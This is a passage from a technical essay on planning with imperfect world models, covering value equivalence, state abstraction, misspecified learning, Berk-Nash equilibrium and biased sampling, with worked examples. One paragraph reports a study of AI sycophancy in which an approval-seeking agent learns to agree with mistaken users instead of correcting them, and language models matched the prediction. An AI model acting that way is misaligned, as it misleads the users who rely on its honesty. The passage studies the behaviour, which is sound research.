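| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In state 1, for instance, the true value is 7 + 1/2 × 2 = 8, and the value in the model is 4 + 1/2 × 8 = 8. All of the model's values are correct, even though every transition and every reward in it is wrong.

The agent has no choices to make in this ring, but the result carries over to environments with choices. According to Proposition 4, if a model gives every policy its true value, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Suppose the planner picks a policy that is optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then some other policy does better in the environment from at least one state. Because the model gives both policies their true values, the other policy also does better in the model, which contradicts the assumption that the planner's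 pick was optimal there.

The same argument works if the model is right only about deterministic policies, which never randomise. Grimm and colleagues give an example of a model that values every deterministic policy correctly but gets some randomising policies wrong. They also explain why the requirement must cover every deterministic policy. Any one of them might be the only optimal policy, and a model that undervalued it could lead the planner to choose a worse one.

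Unlike the set in Definition 1, the set of proper value-equivalent models generally doesn't shrink to a single model, even when every policy is included. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this in a simulated building with four rooms and 104 squares. The agent can try to move in four directions, but its move goes as intended only 80% of the time and is otherwise random. The only reward is in a corner square. They initialized 120 models randomly and trained them to give policies their correct values. In one of the trained models, the agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the simulated building, but the errors in its paths cancelled out in the values.

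Proper value equivalence guarantees only the final values, and a program with a deadline may have to stop planning before it reaches them. In the ring, if the planner starts with values of zero everywhere, one step with the true model gives the three states values of 7, 0 and 0, while one step with the false model gives 4, 1 and 2. After three steps, both give 7, 1.75 and 3.5. The false model is therefore harmless to a program that always completes three steps, but gives the wrong values to one that has to stop after the first. So which errors are harmless depends on the planner's running time as well as the task. Grimm and colleagues define a version of value equivalence for each number of steps k, which requires a model's values to match the true model's only after k steps.

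### A variable that doesn't matter

Diagonal moves show that a model can be wrong about things the task depends on, provided the errors cancel. Errors about something irrelevant to the task don't need to cancel. Suppose a robot's state consists of x, whether a door is open, and y, whether a lamp on the wall is red or green. A push opens the door 90% of the time, and the lamp is equally likely to be red or green at the next step. Under some policy, the robot's future is worth 10 if the door is open and 5 if it is closed, whatever the lamp's colour.

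The robot's model has the door right but is certain that the lamp will be red. After a push, the predictions are as follows.

| Next state | True probability | Model's probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, red | 0.45 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Open, green | 0.45 | 0 | 10 |
| Closed, red | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Closed, green | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

The average value is 9.5 in both columns, although the KL divergence is again infinite. The average would still be 9.5 if the model predicted that the lamp would always be green, or that it would alternate.

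Proposition 3 in the 2021 paper shows more generally that if the value of every policy in the chosen set depends only on x, then the set of proper value-equivalent models is strictly larger than the set of models that pass the one-step test for all functions. The proof builds a family of models like the robot's. These models keep the true rewards and probabilities for x but predict that y will always take one fixed value. Each value of y gives a different model, and at most one can be true.

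The condition on the policies rules out pushing only when the lamp is green, because the lamp's colour then affects when the robot gets through the door. Under this policy, the robot in the real room soon gets a green light and pushes, but in the model the lamp stays red and the robot waits forever. The model therefore gives the policy the wrong value, so Proposition 4, which requires correct values for all deterministic policies, doesn't apply to the model.

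The planner will still find an optimal policy if the lamp affects neither the rewards nor the door. The best achievable value then depends only on x, and the model is right about everything that determines that value, so the actions that look best in the model really are best. If the lamp instead showed whether someone had locked the door, the effect of a push would depend on the lamp's colour, and errors about the colour could lose the agent a lot of reward.

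Prediction tests can fail to show whether a model's omissions and errors matter for control. The robot's model, for example, does terribly on a forecasting test. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that researchers need separate tests for what a model's internal state contributes to forecasting and to control.

### Errors about risk

These results assume that the agent cares only about its expected reward. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong for an agent that also cares about risk. Their example has one state and two actions. Action a always gives zero reward, and action b gives a random reward with mean zero. With γ = 1/2, the total discounted reward from always choosing b is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. A model in which b also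 always gives zero reward assigns every policy its true value of zero, so it is proper value-equivalent.

An agent that dislikes variability should choose a, but the two actions look identical in the model, so the agent might choose b. Kastner and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal plans only if the agent's standard is expected reward, or something that always rises with it. For other standards, they require the model to match the whole distribution of total reward under each policy, which they prove is enough for any attitude to risk.

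The problem can affect bounded optimality even though V is an expected utility, because U depends on the whole history and need not be a sum of rewards. If a loss of 2 lowers U by more than a gain of 2 raises it, a program that maximises expected utility has to take the spread of rewards into account. An error about the spread can therefore be harmless under one utility function but reduce expected utility under another, even in the same environment.

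### Merging states

The robot could also leave the lamp out of its model. It would then treat "open, red" and "open, green" as one state. This is state abstraction, in which a program sorts the real states into groups and plans or learns as if each group were a single state.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) ranks ways of grouping the states of a Markov decision process (MDP) by what the states in a group must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the ranking. The ranking uses action values, meaning the expected future reward from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. Each of the five conditions is weaker than the one before, so it allows more merging.

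| States in a group must share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities to other groups, for each action | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under the optimal policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the highest-rated actions are optimal |
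| The best action | Can fail | Can fail |

Q-learning is a method that estimates action values from experience without a model. Under the first condition, the program keeps a complete but coarser model of the environment. Under the fourth, it may no longer be able to predict the results of inferior actions, but it can still plan perfectly.

The last condition can cause a problem. An agent may need to distinguish two states that call for the same action, because it may have to choose which one to go to.

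Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The room on the left contains a parcel worth 10, and the room on the right contains one worth 1. Going left costs 1 and going right is free. In either room the best action is to pick up the parcel, so the last condition lets the program merge the rooms. If the merged model averages them, it predicts a parcel worth 5.5 behind each door. Going left then seems worth 4.5 and going right 5.5, so the robot goes right and earns 1, when it would have earned 9 by going left. The fourth condition doesn't allow this merger, because picking up the parcel is worth 10 in one room and 1 in the other.

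A program that already contains the rules "in the hall, go left" and "in a room, pick up the parcel" doesn't have this problem. It can use the merged states forever and earn 9 every time. Merging the states hurts only if the program still has to work out or learn what to do. V includes any learning while the program runs, so on tasks that require learning, the best program may need distinctions that a finished set of rules wouldn't need.

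Walsh and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a family of grid worlds. Each state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. Besides moving around, the agent can raise the colour or the counter, but both cost reward and neither helps. They looked at which variables three of the conditions retain:

- Preserving the optimal policy's action values requires X, Y and the colour, because raising the colour costs more for some colours than for others.
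- Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y. The agent should never raise the colour, so the exact cost of doing so doesn't matter.
- Preserving the best action alone requires only X.

When Walsh and colleagues carried the groups over to new grids from the same family, planning with only X produced a suboptimal policy. Planning with X and Y was always optimal, and it used no more states on grids with many colours and counter values than on grids with few.

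*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) draws on the ranking for language-model agents, which have to decide how much of a long history to retain. Its abstractions don't have to preserve a model of the environment.

In practice, two states rarely match exactly on any of these conditions. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore study what happens when an agent merges states that are only nearly alike. Merging them can lower the agent's performance, but the paper gives an upper bound on the loss, which may be small.

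A planner can tolerate a false model as well as an incomplete one. Merging states only leaves information out, but value equivalence also permits errors. The false model of the ring, for example, keeps all three states separate but gets every transition wrong.

### What breaks the tie

This gives a designer no reason to prefer a false model. The true model is value-equivalent to itself for every set of policies and functions, so it is always among the equally good models if the program can represent it. Grimm and colleagues conclude only that we can choose between equivalent models on other grounds, such as which is simpler to represent or learn. According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), methods that learn models in this way, such as the game-playing program MuZero, don't address whether their training singles out one model from the rest.

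Most of what an accurate model contains has no bearing on which policy is best for one particular set of rewards, so an optimal program's model can potentially leave out a lot. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* calculates that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 2^10 deterministic policies. If each is equally likely beforehand to be optimal, learning which one is optimal provides 10 bits of information. By comparison, writing down the 180 free numbers in the transition table to one decimal digit takes about 600 bits.

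*Deciding What to Model* (2022) formalizes the choice between models using rate-distortion theory, which covers how few bits are needed to describe something to within a given error. Here, a simplified model's error is how much it changes the planner's value calculations. A designer can fix the acceptable loss in performance and look for the simplest model, or fix the agent's capacity and look for the best model that fits. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) points out that, with this measure of error, the agent uses its capacity for the parts of the model that it needs for planning.

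Under Definition 6, however, leaving memory empty doesn't in itself raise V. A simpler model raises V only if the program can use the memory or time it saves to act better or sooner.

Suppose the lamp on the robot's wall can show 100 colours instead of two. The lamp and door together then have 200 states, so the full transition table for a single action has 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries. A table for the door alone has four. A planner that works through every entry needs 10,000 times as many multiplications for the full table. If the robot has to act before the planner finishes them, the program that leaves out the lamp scores higher. But on a machine that can store the full table and finish in time, the two programs get the same score.

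## If the true model does not fit in memory, is the most accurate substitute the best?

The robot could leave the 100-colour lamp out of its model without performing any worse, because the lamp affected neither the door nor the rewards. In a more complicated world, the details that matter may take up more memory than the machine has. In that case, every model the program can hold is wrong about something relevant to the task.

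Statisticians call a set of candidate models misspecified if it doesn't contain the true one. When the true model doesn't fit in memory, the models that do fit can be treated as a misspecified set. The model in that set with the lowest KL divergence from the truth doesn't always lead to the most reward, though it seems the natural choice and ordinary statistical learning tends to find it.

### Two models of a coin

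Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, give a very small example. A coin lands heads with probability 0.7. An agent guesses each toss and earns a dollar when it is right. It can hold only two models of the coin, one that gives heads a probability of 0.45 and one that gives it 0.9. (Anyone designing a real program for this coin would just store 0.7. The coin stands in for a world whose true model is too big to store.)

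The KL divergences from the truth are

0.45 model: 0.7 × log(0.7/0.45) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.55) ≈ 0.127

0.9 model: 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

By this measure the 0.45 model is more accurate. But an agent that believes the 0.45 model considers tails slightly more likely, so it guesses tails every time and wins 30% of the time. An agent that believes the 0.9 model guesses heads every time and wins 70% of the time, as often as it would if it knew the true probability.

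An agent that starts out undecided and updates by Bayes' rule ends up with the losing belief. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 0.9 model, because 0.9 is twice 0.45. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.45 model by 5.5, because 0.55 is 5.5 times 0.1. Heads are more common, but each tail shifts the odds much more. After 70 heads and 30 tails, an agent that began with even odds favours the 0.45 model by about 14 to 1. After 1,000 tosses in the same proportions, the odds are more than 200 billion to 1.

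The 0.45 model is more accurate only on some measures. Its probability of heads is off by 0.25, while the 0.9 model's is off by 0.2. According to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), the logarithmic score, which corresponds to KL divergence, favours forecasts that err towards uncertainty. The spherical score favours forecasts that err towards confidence, and the Brier score, which uses the squared error, favours neither. All three rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting the true probabilities. The true model therefore ranks first under each rule, and only the ranking of imperfect models can differ. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) concludes that the choice of rule has to suit the application, because it determines which of two imperfect forecasts ranks higher.

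A different measure of accuracy doesn't solve the problem in general, though. If the two models put the probability of heads at 0.49 and 0.95, the first would be closer to the truth in both KL divergence (0.09 against 0.32) and simple error (0.21 against 0.25), but an agent using it would still guess tails.

A more serious objection is that the agent loses only because of how it uses its model. A program that stores 0.45 and guesses heads whenever the stored number is above 0.4 also wins 70% of the time, as does a program that always guesses heads and has no model. Definition 6 allows both, so a bounded-optimal program doesn't have to hold the less accurate model. Massari and Newton's example applies to programs that always take the action their own model recommends, and for those programs the less accurate model can be the better one to install.

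### What an error costs

The ranking of the two models reverses if the agent has a different task. Suppose that on each toss it divides all its wealth between heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs, at even odds. The stake on the winning side doubles and the agent loses the rest. Its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. If it puts a share q on heads, its log wealth changes on average by

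0.7 × log(2q) + 0.3 × log(2(1 − q))

per toss. This is about −0.045 under the 0.45 model and −0.071 under the 0.9 model. Both agents go broke, but the one with the more accurate model does so more slowly. After 70 heads and 30 tails it has about 1.1% of its wealth left, and the other agent has 0.08%. An agent that knew the true probability would have multiplied its wealth by about 3,700.

Dividing wealth this way, which investors call the Kelly criterion, maximises an agent's expected log wealth given its beliefs. Massari and Newton show for an equivalent investment problem that, with logarithmic utility, an agent using the model with the lowest KL divergence always earns the most.

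To see why, subtract the agent's growth rate from the growth rate of someone who knows the truth and stakes 0.7 on heads. The factors of 2 cancel, leaving

0.7 × log(0.7/q) + 0.3 × log(0.3/(1 − q))

This is the KL divergence, so each agent's loss from its false belief is the 0.127 or 0.154 calculated earlier. In the guessing game, a belief matters only by being above or below 1/2, but when the agent divides its wealth, any change in its belief changes its stakes. Overconfidence is then expensive, because an agent with the 0.9 model puts only a tenth of its wealth on tails and loses 80% of its wealth whenever the coin lands tails.

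A third task gives another measure of error. Suppose the agent can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It buys whenever the price is below its probability of heads. With the 0.45 model it passes up good tickets priced between 0.45 and 0.7, and with the 0.9 model it overpays for tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.9. The average loss is half the squared error in the agent's probability, so the Brier score is the right measure of accuracy for this task.

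| Task | Loss with the 0.45 model | Loss with the 0.9 model |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the toss | 0.4 | 0 |
| Divide wealth, log utility | 0.127 | 0.154 |
| Buy tickets at random prices | 0.031 | 0.020 |

Changing only the utility function can change which model is better. If the agent that bets at even odds cared about expected wealth instead of log wealth, it would stake everything on the side it thought more likely. Its expected wealth would grow by 40% per toss with the 0.9 model and shrink by 40% with the 0.45 model.

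### When the agent's actions produce its data

The agent's guess doesn't affect how the coin lands, but more often an agent's actions affect what it observes. A program that learns from experience then fits its model to data that its own policy produced. The fitted model changes the policy, which changes the data.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define where this process can come to rest. An agent has a set of possible models, each of which gives the probabilities of the consequences of every action. Its strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

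- The strategy maximises the agent's expected payoff given the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to the models in the set that fit best. The measure of fit is the KL divergence between the true and predicted consequences of each action, weighted by how often the strategy takes that action.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, requires the belief to be correct, whereas a Berk-Nash equilibrium only requires it to be the best available. Berk is the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that Bayesian learning with a misspecified set of models ends up at the ones with the lowest KL divergence. For the coin, the only Berk-Nash equilibrium is to believe the 0.45 model and guess tails.

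Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they study, with finitely many actions and consequences, has a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends this, under certain conditions, to agents whose actions keep changing but whose long-run action frequencies converge.

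One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. True average sales are 42 − 4 × price, so the monopolist sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. But the monopolist considers only demand lines with sales between 33 and 40 at a price of zero, falling by between 3 and 3.5 for each unit of price. If the price is always 2, the best fit is 40 − 3 × price. This line correctly predicts sales of 34 at a price of 2, but it predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100. So the monopolist raises the price. At a price of 10, sales are only 2, and every line in the set that fits this predicts more revenue at the low price.

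The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other one. In this equilibrium, the seller believes that demand is 40 − (10/3) × price, and so expects the same revenue at both prices. The false model does little harm here, since average revenue is 66.7 and the best possible is 68.

The loss can be much larger. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. The agent in the paper can agree or give an honest correction, and its goal is approval. Its model has room for only one number, θ. The model predicts that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ.

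Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of honest ones. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, and concludes that honesty would get only 40%. It keeps agreeing and never finds out that honesty would do better, even though its model perfectly predicts everything it observes. An agent that is always honest sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest. The formula of Xu and colleagues puts the tipping point at 75%, and an agent that agrees more often than that learns to always agree. An agent that can store both approval rates, and has some experience of both actions, would choose honesty.

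Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist for this agent if users approve of more than half of its honest answers and less than half of its agreeing ones. In their experiments, six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts. This is some evidence that the theory describes how such models behave, but weaker evidence that their beliefs about approval consist of a single number, because very different combinations of belief and utility can lead to the same choices.

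The best fit can also be harmless. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a progressive income tax. If the worker assumes that tax is always the same percentage of income, the best fit is the average rate. That is lower than the rate on an extra dollar, so the worker works too much. A worker who assumes that tax rises along a straight line, which need not start at zero, is also wrong about the tax schedule. But the slope of the best-fitting line equals the true expected rate on an extra dollar at the income this worker chooses, so the worker puts in the right amount of effort. Both workers use the most accurate model in their sets, but only the second worker's model gives the correct rate on an extra dollar, which is what the choice of effort depends on.

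### Which models selection favours

A designer who searches for the program with the highest V selects for results, and evolution does something similar. Massari and Newton show that a population of Bayesian learners with a misspecified set of models can be vulnerable to invaders who learn from payoffs instead. The invaders' rule resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, but it uses a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff from following the model. In the guessing game, each correct guess multiplies a model's weight by e, about 2.7. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the 0.9 model is ahead by a factor of e^40.

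Massari and Newton (2026), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, consider an agent that cares about accuracy as well as payoffs. It picks the model and action that maximise

α × expected payoff + (1 − α) × expected log-likelihood

subject to the action being the best one according to the model. The expected log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what happens. For the coin it is highest when the KL divergence is lowest. The weight α runs from 0, for an agent that cares only about accuracy, to 1, for an agent that cares only about payoffs. By Massari and Newton's formula, the 0.9 model wins the guessing game as soon as α is above about 0.06.

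They then ask which models spread if those that bring higher payoffs gain more followers. If each individual faces a separate toss, the models with the highest expected payoff take over, as if α were 1. But if everyone faces the same toss, the models with the highest expected logarithm of payoff take over, because a group that loses nearly everything in one bad period has little left to grow from.

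In the wealth-dividing bet, selection can favour either model, depending on whether the tosses are separate or shared, even when everyone uses the same betting rule. Suppose each group grows or shrinks in proportion to its members' wealth. With separate tosses, the followers of the 0.9 model multiply by 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.32 per toss on average, and the followers of the 0.45 model by only 0.96. With a shared toss, the relevant rates are the earlier −0.071 for the 0.9 model and −0.045 for the 0.45 model. Both groups shrink, but the followers of the 0.45 model shrink more slowly and eventually make up almost the whole population.

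According to Massari and Newton, individuals who play a Berk-Nash equilibrium in such a society go extinct unless they also happen to do well on the combined goal. They can fall short, as the monopolist does. If the monopolist kept the equilibrium belief but always charged 2, revenue would rise to 68 and the belief would fit the data better. This is not an equilibrium, because a Bayesian who always charged 2 would learn a different belief. But selection can only spread models that someone in the population already follows.

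Massari and Newton's earlier invasion result assumes that nobody can recognise an invader. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies games in which players can see which group an opponent belongs to and adapt to it. In these games, a false model can displace even the correct one. For example, players who wrongly think that the outcome depends only on their own strategy won't adjust to their opponents, so rational opponents have to adjust to them. The false belief is in effect a commitment, and a bounded-optimal program could get the same advantage by combining a true model with a rule that it must stick to its strategy. If no one else is responding to the agent, no model can give it a higher payoff than the true one, provided the agent can store the true model and use it to work out the best strategy.

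### Fitting a model for a planner

The coin example has only two outcomes and no later steps. For agents that plan many steps ahead, the alternative to the most accurate model is a value-equivalent model, which lets the planner calculate the same values as it would with the true model. A value-equivalent model may fit in memory even if the true model doesn't. According to Proposition 3 in the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues, fitting by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising average KL divergence, can miss such a model even when it is among the candidate models.

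An example with three states illustrates the problem. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever a step ends in state 1. From states 2 and 3 it always goes back to state 1, and in state 1 it chooses between actions a and b. Its model can store only one number for each action, the probability of moving to state 2, and must split the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3.

| Model | Action a: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action b: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Planner's choice |
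|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Fitted to values | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The maximum-likelihood model gets the chance of moving to state 2 exactly right, so it badly underestimates how often action a leaves the agent in state 1. The model fitted to values estimates the chance of ending up in state 1 as accurately as it can. This requires giving a move to state 2 zero probability, though action a leads there 40% of the time. Its KL divergence is therefore infinite, but its planner picks the better action, a. Always choosing a earns about 0.71 per step, compared with about 0.63 for b.

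No model in this set is exactly value-equivalent, because none can make the chance of staying in state 1 higher than 0.5. If action a led to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each, the model fitted to values would be exactly value-equivalent and maximum likelihood would still choose b, which is the situation in Proposition 3.

Grimm and colleagues tested whether this matters in three simulated environments: a four-room building with 68 states; Catch, a game with 250 states in which a paddle has to intercept a falling ball; and cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the states are continuous. In each environment, they collected 1,000,000 transitions by acting at random. They fitted one model for accurate prediction and another for value equivalence, used each to produce a policy, and measured how well that policy did in the environment itself. They repeated this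 over 30 runs.

The experiments imitated limited memory by restricting the rank of the models. In the two environments with finitely many states, a rank of k meant that every row of the transition table had to be a mixture of the same k distributions. With 68 states, the full table for one action has 4,624 entries, but a table of rank 10 needs only 1,360 numbers. The cart-pole experiment restricted the layers of a neural network in a similar way.

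One set of experiments, in the four rooms and Catch, fitted the models to the value functions of randomly generated policies. The models fitted for value equivalence did better in every comparison, especially when the rank was low. But the comparison was somewhat unfair, because the experimenters calculated those value functions from the real environment, and an agent that is still learning wouldn't have them.

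Their other experiments are more convincing. In these, the models only had to be right about functions that the agent could represent. In Catch, these were functions that gave the same value to every state in a cluster. In cart-pole, they were five randomly generated neural networks, which the experimenters replaced at every training step. The value-equivalent models still did better in most comparisons, sometimes by a lot. But all three environments are small and have a single fixed goal, so the results are weak evidence about agents that have to pursue many goals with one model.

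Fitting for accuracy has an advantage when data are scarce and the set is nearly good enough. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares three ways to turn data into a decision. The first fits a model by likelihood and then optimises, the second fits the model by how good its decisions are, and the third uses no model and chooses whatever would have worked best on past data. For the coin, the third method means guessing the side that has come up more often. If the set contains the true model, likelihood does best as the data accumulate. If it doesn't, the order reverses, and only the method without a model is sure to approach the best possible decision.

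In between, the answer depends on how wrong the set is. Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, find that fitting for decisions does better when the set is misspecified, but that maximizing likelihood can still do better when the set almost contains the truth. Because V counts mistakes made while learning, a program with little data and almost enough memory may score higher if it fits its model for accuracy, even if a model fitted for decisions would eventually do better.

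## If computation is short, can a distorted model do better than the true one?

A program that has the true model in memory may not have time to use all of it. It might simulate only a few of the possible outcomes, for example, or plan only a few steps ahead. These shortcuts cause errors, and an error in the model can sometimes offset them. The program then performs better with that false model than with the true one, as long as it keeps using the same shortcut.

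### Simulating only a few outcomes

A gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 5 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected value of 4.95 − 10 = −5.05, so a program should reject it. A real program would calculate this directly, but most decisions have far too many possible outcomes to list. For those decisions, it can use its model to simulate a few outcomes and average the results.

If the program simulates ten outcomes at their true frequencies, the loss comes up at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, it draws ten gains and wrongly accepts, even though its model is perfect and its estimates average −5.05 over many repetitions.

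Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, derive a better way to use the ten simulations. Their starting point is importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. The program draws each outcome o from a distorted distribution q instead of the true distribution p. To compensate, it weights each simulated outcome by p(o)/q(o), adds up the weighted utilities and divides by the total weight. The variance of the resulting estimate is approximately lowest when

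q(o) is proportional to p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where u(o) is the utility of the outcome and ū is the expected utility. The program should therefore simulate extreme outcomes more often than they really happen.

For the gamble, the product is 0.01 × 994.95 for the loss and 0.99 × 10.05 for the gain. Both are about 9.95, so the program should simulate the loss half the time. After reweighting, each simulated gain counts 99 times as much as each simulated loss. The program rejects the gamble if at least four of its ten simulations are losses, which happens 83% of the time.

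A program could also avoid this gamble by rejecting everything, so a fair test needs a gamble that is worth taking. If the gain is 15 instead of 5, the expected value is +4.85. The optimal rule accepts this gamble only 62% of the time, while a program that samples at true frequencies accepts it 90% of the time. But that program also accepts the bad gamble 90% of the time. If the two gambles are equally common, the program loses 0.09 per gamble on average, while the optimal rule earns 1.08 and perfect choices would earn 2.42.

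The advantage grows as the bad outcome gets worse or rarer. Lieder and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette, with a five in six chance of a small thrill worth 1 and a one in six chance of death, worth minus a billion. To decline the game at least 99.99% of the time, the person needs 51 simulations at true frequencies but only one with the distorted distribution. For a one-in-a-million disaster, such as dying on a motorcycle ride without a helmet, the person would need nearly 700,000 simulations at true frequencies to have an even chance of simulating the disaster once or more.

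The optimal rule uses ū, which is the number the program is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest replacing ū with the average utility of past outcomes in similar situations, or with zero if the program has no such outcomes to use. They call this utility-weighted sampling. With zero, each simulated gain counts as one vote for the gamble and each simulated loss as one vote against it, whatever its size. In the bad gamble, the program then simulates the loss 67% of the time. If it breaks ties at random, it rejects the bad gamble 86% of the time and accepts the good one 73% of the time. The optimal rule does worse on both gambles because it minimises the variance of the estimate, not the number of wrong choices.

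### A false belief or a way of searching?

A program that reweights its simulations doesn't seem to have a false model of the world, because it needs the true probabilities, or at least their ratio, to calculate the weights. The distortion affects only which outcomes it simulates. Without the reweighting, it would in effect treat the loss as 50% likely, reject both gambles almost every time, and earn about nothing.

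The voting program is harder to classify. Its simulator produces the loss 67% of the time, and no later step corrects this frequency. Instead, the program ignores that the loss is 200 times the size of the gain. It overstates the probability of the loss and understates its size, and the two errors cancel, as they did for the agent that overrated the chance of rain and underrated the harm of getting wet. If the simulator is the program's world model, then the program makes good decisions with a false model.

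Neither program has to calculate the distorted distribution explicitly. Lieder and colleagues propose that, in people, every experience leaves a memory trace whose strength is proportional to how extreme the experience was, and that stronger traces come to mind more often. A gambler who has lost a dollar 1,345 times and won $1,000 once may therefore recall the win about as readily as the losses.

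Reweighting only partly corrects for this, because the estimate is biased when there are few samples. If the program used ten simulations of the bad gamble to estimate how often the loss happens, its answer would average 1.4% instead of 1%. Lieder and colleagues predicted that people would overestimate frequencies in the same way, and more so for more extreme events. They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After they excluded 22 people who failed attention checks, the rank correlation between extremity and overestimation was 0.46. Participants overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated moving house by 52%. The correlation fits the theory but doesn't establish the mechanism, since extreme events also get more media coverage, which earlier research had linked to overestimation.

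### Choosing with noisy numbers

A program may start with a precise probability and later lose some of the precision, for example when it stores the number in a small or unreliable memory. *Perceiving Prospects Properly* (Steiner and Stewart, 2016) shows that it is often better for the resulting errors to be biased than to average out to zero. An agent tends to choose an option when noise has made it look better than it is, so even an agent whose perceptions are right on average overvalues what it chooses. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

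Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains, and the true probability of rain is 0.5. The program stores 0.5 but recalls a number that is either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. It buys the ticket if the price is below the recalled number. Three quarters of tickets cost between 0.5 and 1 and the rest between 0 and 0.5, with prices spread evenly within each range.

When the program recalls 0.7, it buys tickets priced between 0.5 and 0.7. These are 30% of all tickets, and it loses an average of 0.1 on each. When it recalls 0.3, it misses the tickets priced between 0.3 and 0.5. These are only 10% of all tickets, and it would have earned an average of 0.1 on each. Its average loss compared with perfect recall is (0.03 + 0.01)/2 = 0.02.

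If the program instead stores 0.4, it recalls 0.6 or 0.2. It then makes fewer bad purchases but misses more good ones, and the average loss falls to 0.015. The winner's curse also shrinks. The program's average estimate of the value of the tickets it buys is 0.61 if it stores the true probability and 0.52 if it stores the false one.

The winner's curse alone doesn't make a bias worthwhile, though. If prices were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the program would still overvalue the tickets it bought, valuing them at 0.58 on average. But storing 0.5 would be best, because overestimates and underestimates of the same size would lose the same amount of money. If most tickets were cheap, storing a number above 0.5 would be best.

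Gossner and Steiner (2018), in *On the Cost of Misperception*, give a general formula for what such errors cost. Let v(p) be the expected payoff, averaged over the agent's tasks, if it knows the true probability p. The expected loss from acting on q instead is

L(p, q) = the integral, from s = p to s = q, of v″(s) × (s − p)

where v″ is the second derivative of v. A wrong probability changes the agent's choice only if two options are tied at some probability s between p and q. The factor v″(s) measures how common such ties are at s and how quickly one option pulls ahead of the other on either side of the tie. For the tickets, v″(s) is simply how densely prices are packed around s. If v″ is higher just above the true probability than just below it, overestimates cost more, and the best number to store is too low.

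The same noise can therefore favour opposite biases in different environments. In Steiner and Stewart's model, the agent chooses between a fixed payoff and a lottery with two random rewards. If the fixed payoff is high, the lottery's value is rarely close to it when the two rewards are about equally likely, because a high reward and a low one tend to average out. Close choices are more common when the probability of one reward is near 0 or 1, so that the lottery's value depends mostly on a single reward. For a small probability, an error towards zero then reduces the agent's reward more than an error towards 1/2, so the agent does best if it overestimates small probabilities. Psychologists have found this pattern in people's choices. But if every option is a lottery with random rewards, close choices are most common near 1/2, and Gossner and Steiner show that the agent should underestimate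 small probabilities.

They also apply the formula to job interviews. A firm tests two applicants in two rounds and wants to hire the one with the higher total score, but it remembers the first-round results imperfectly. Most second-round differences are small, so the choice is usually close only if the first-round difference was also small. Underestimating the first-round difference is therefore more likely to lead to the wrong hire than overestimating it, so the firm does best if it exaggerates the difference it remembers.

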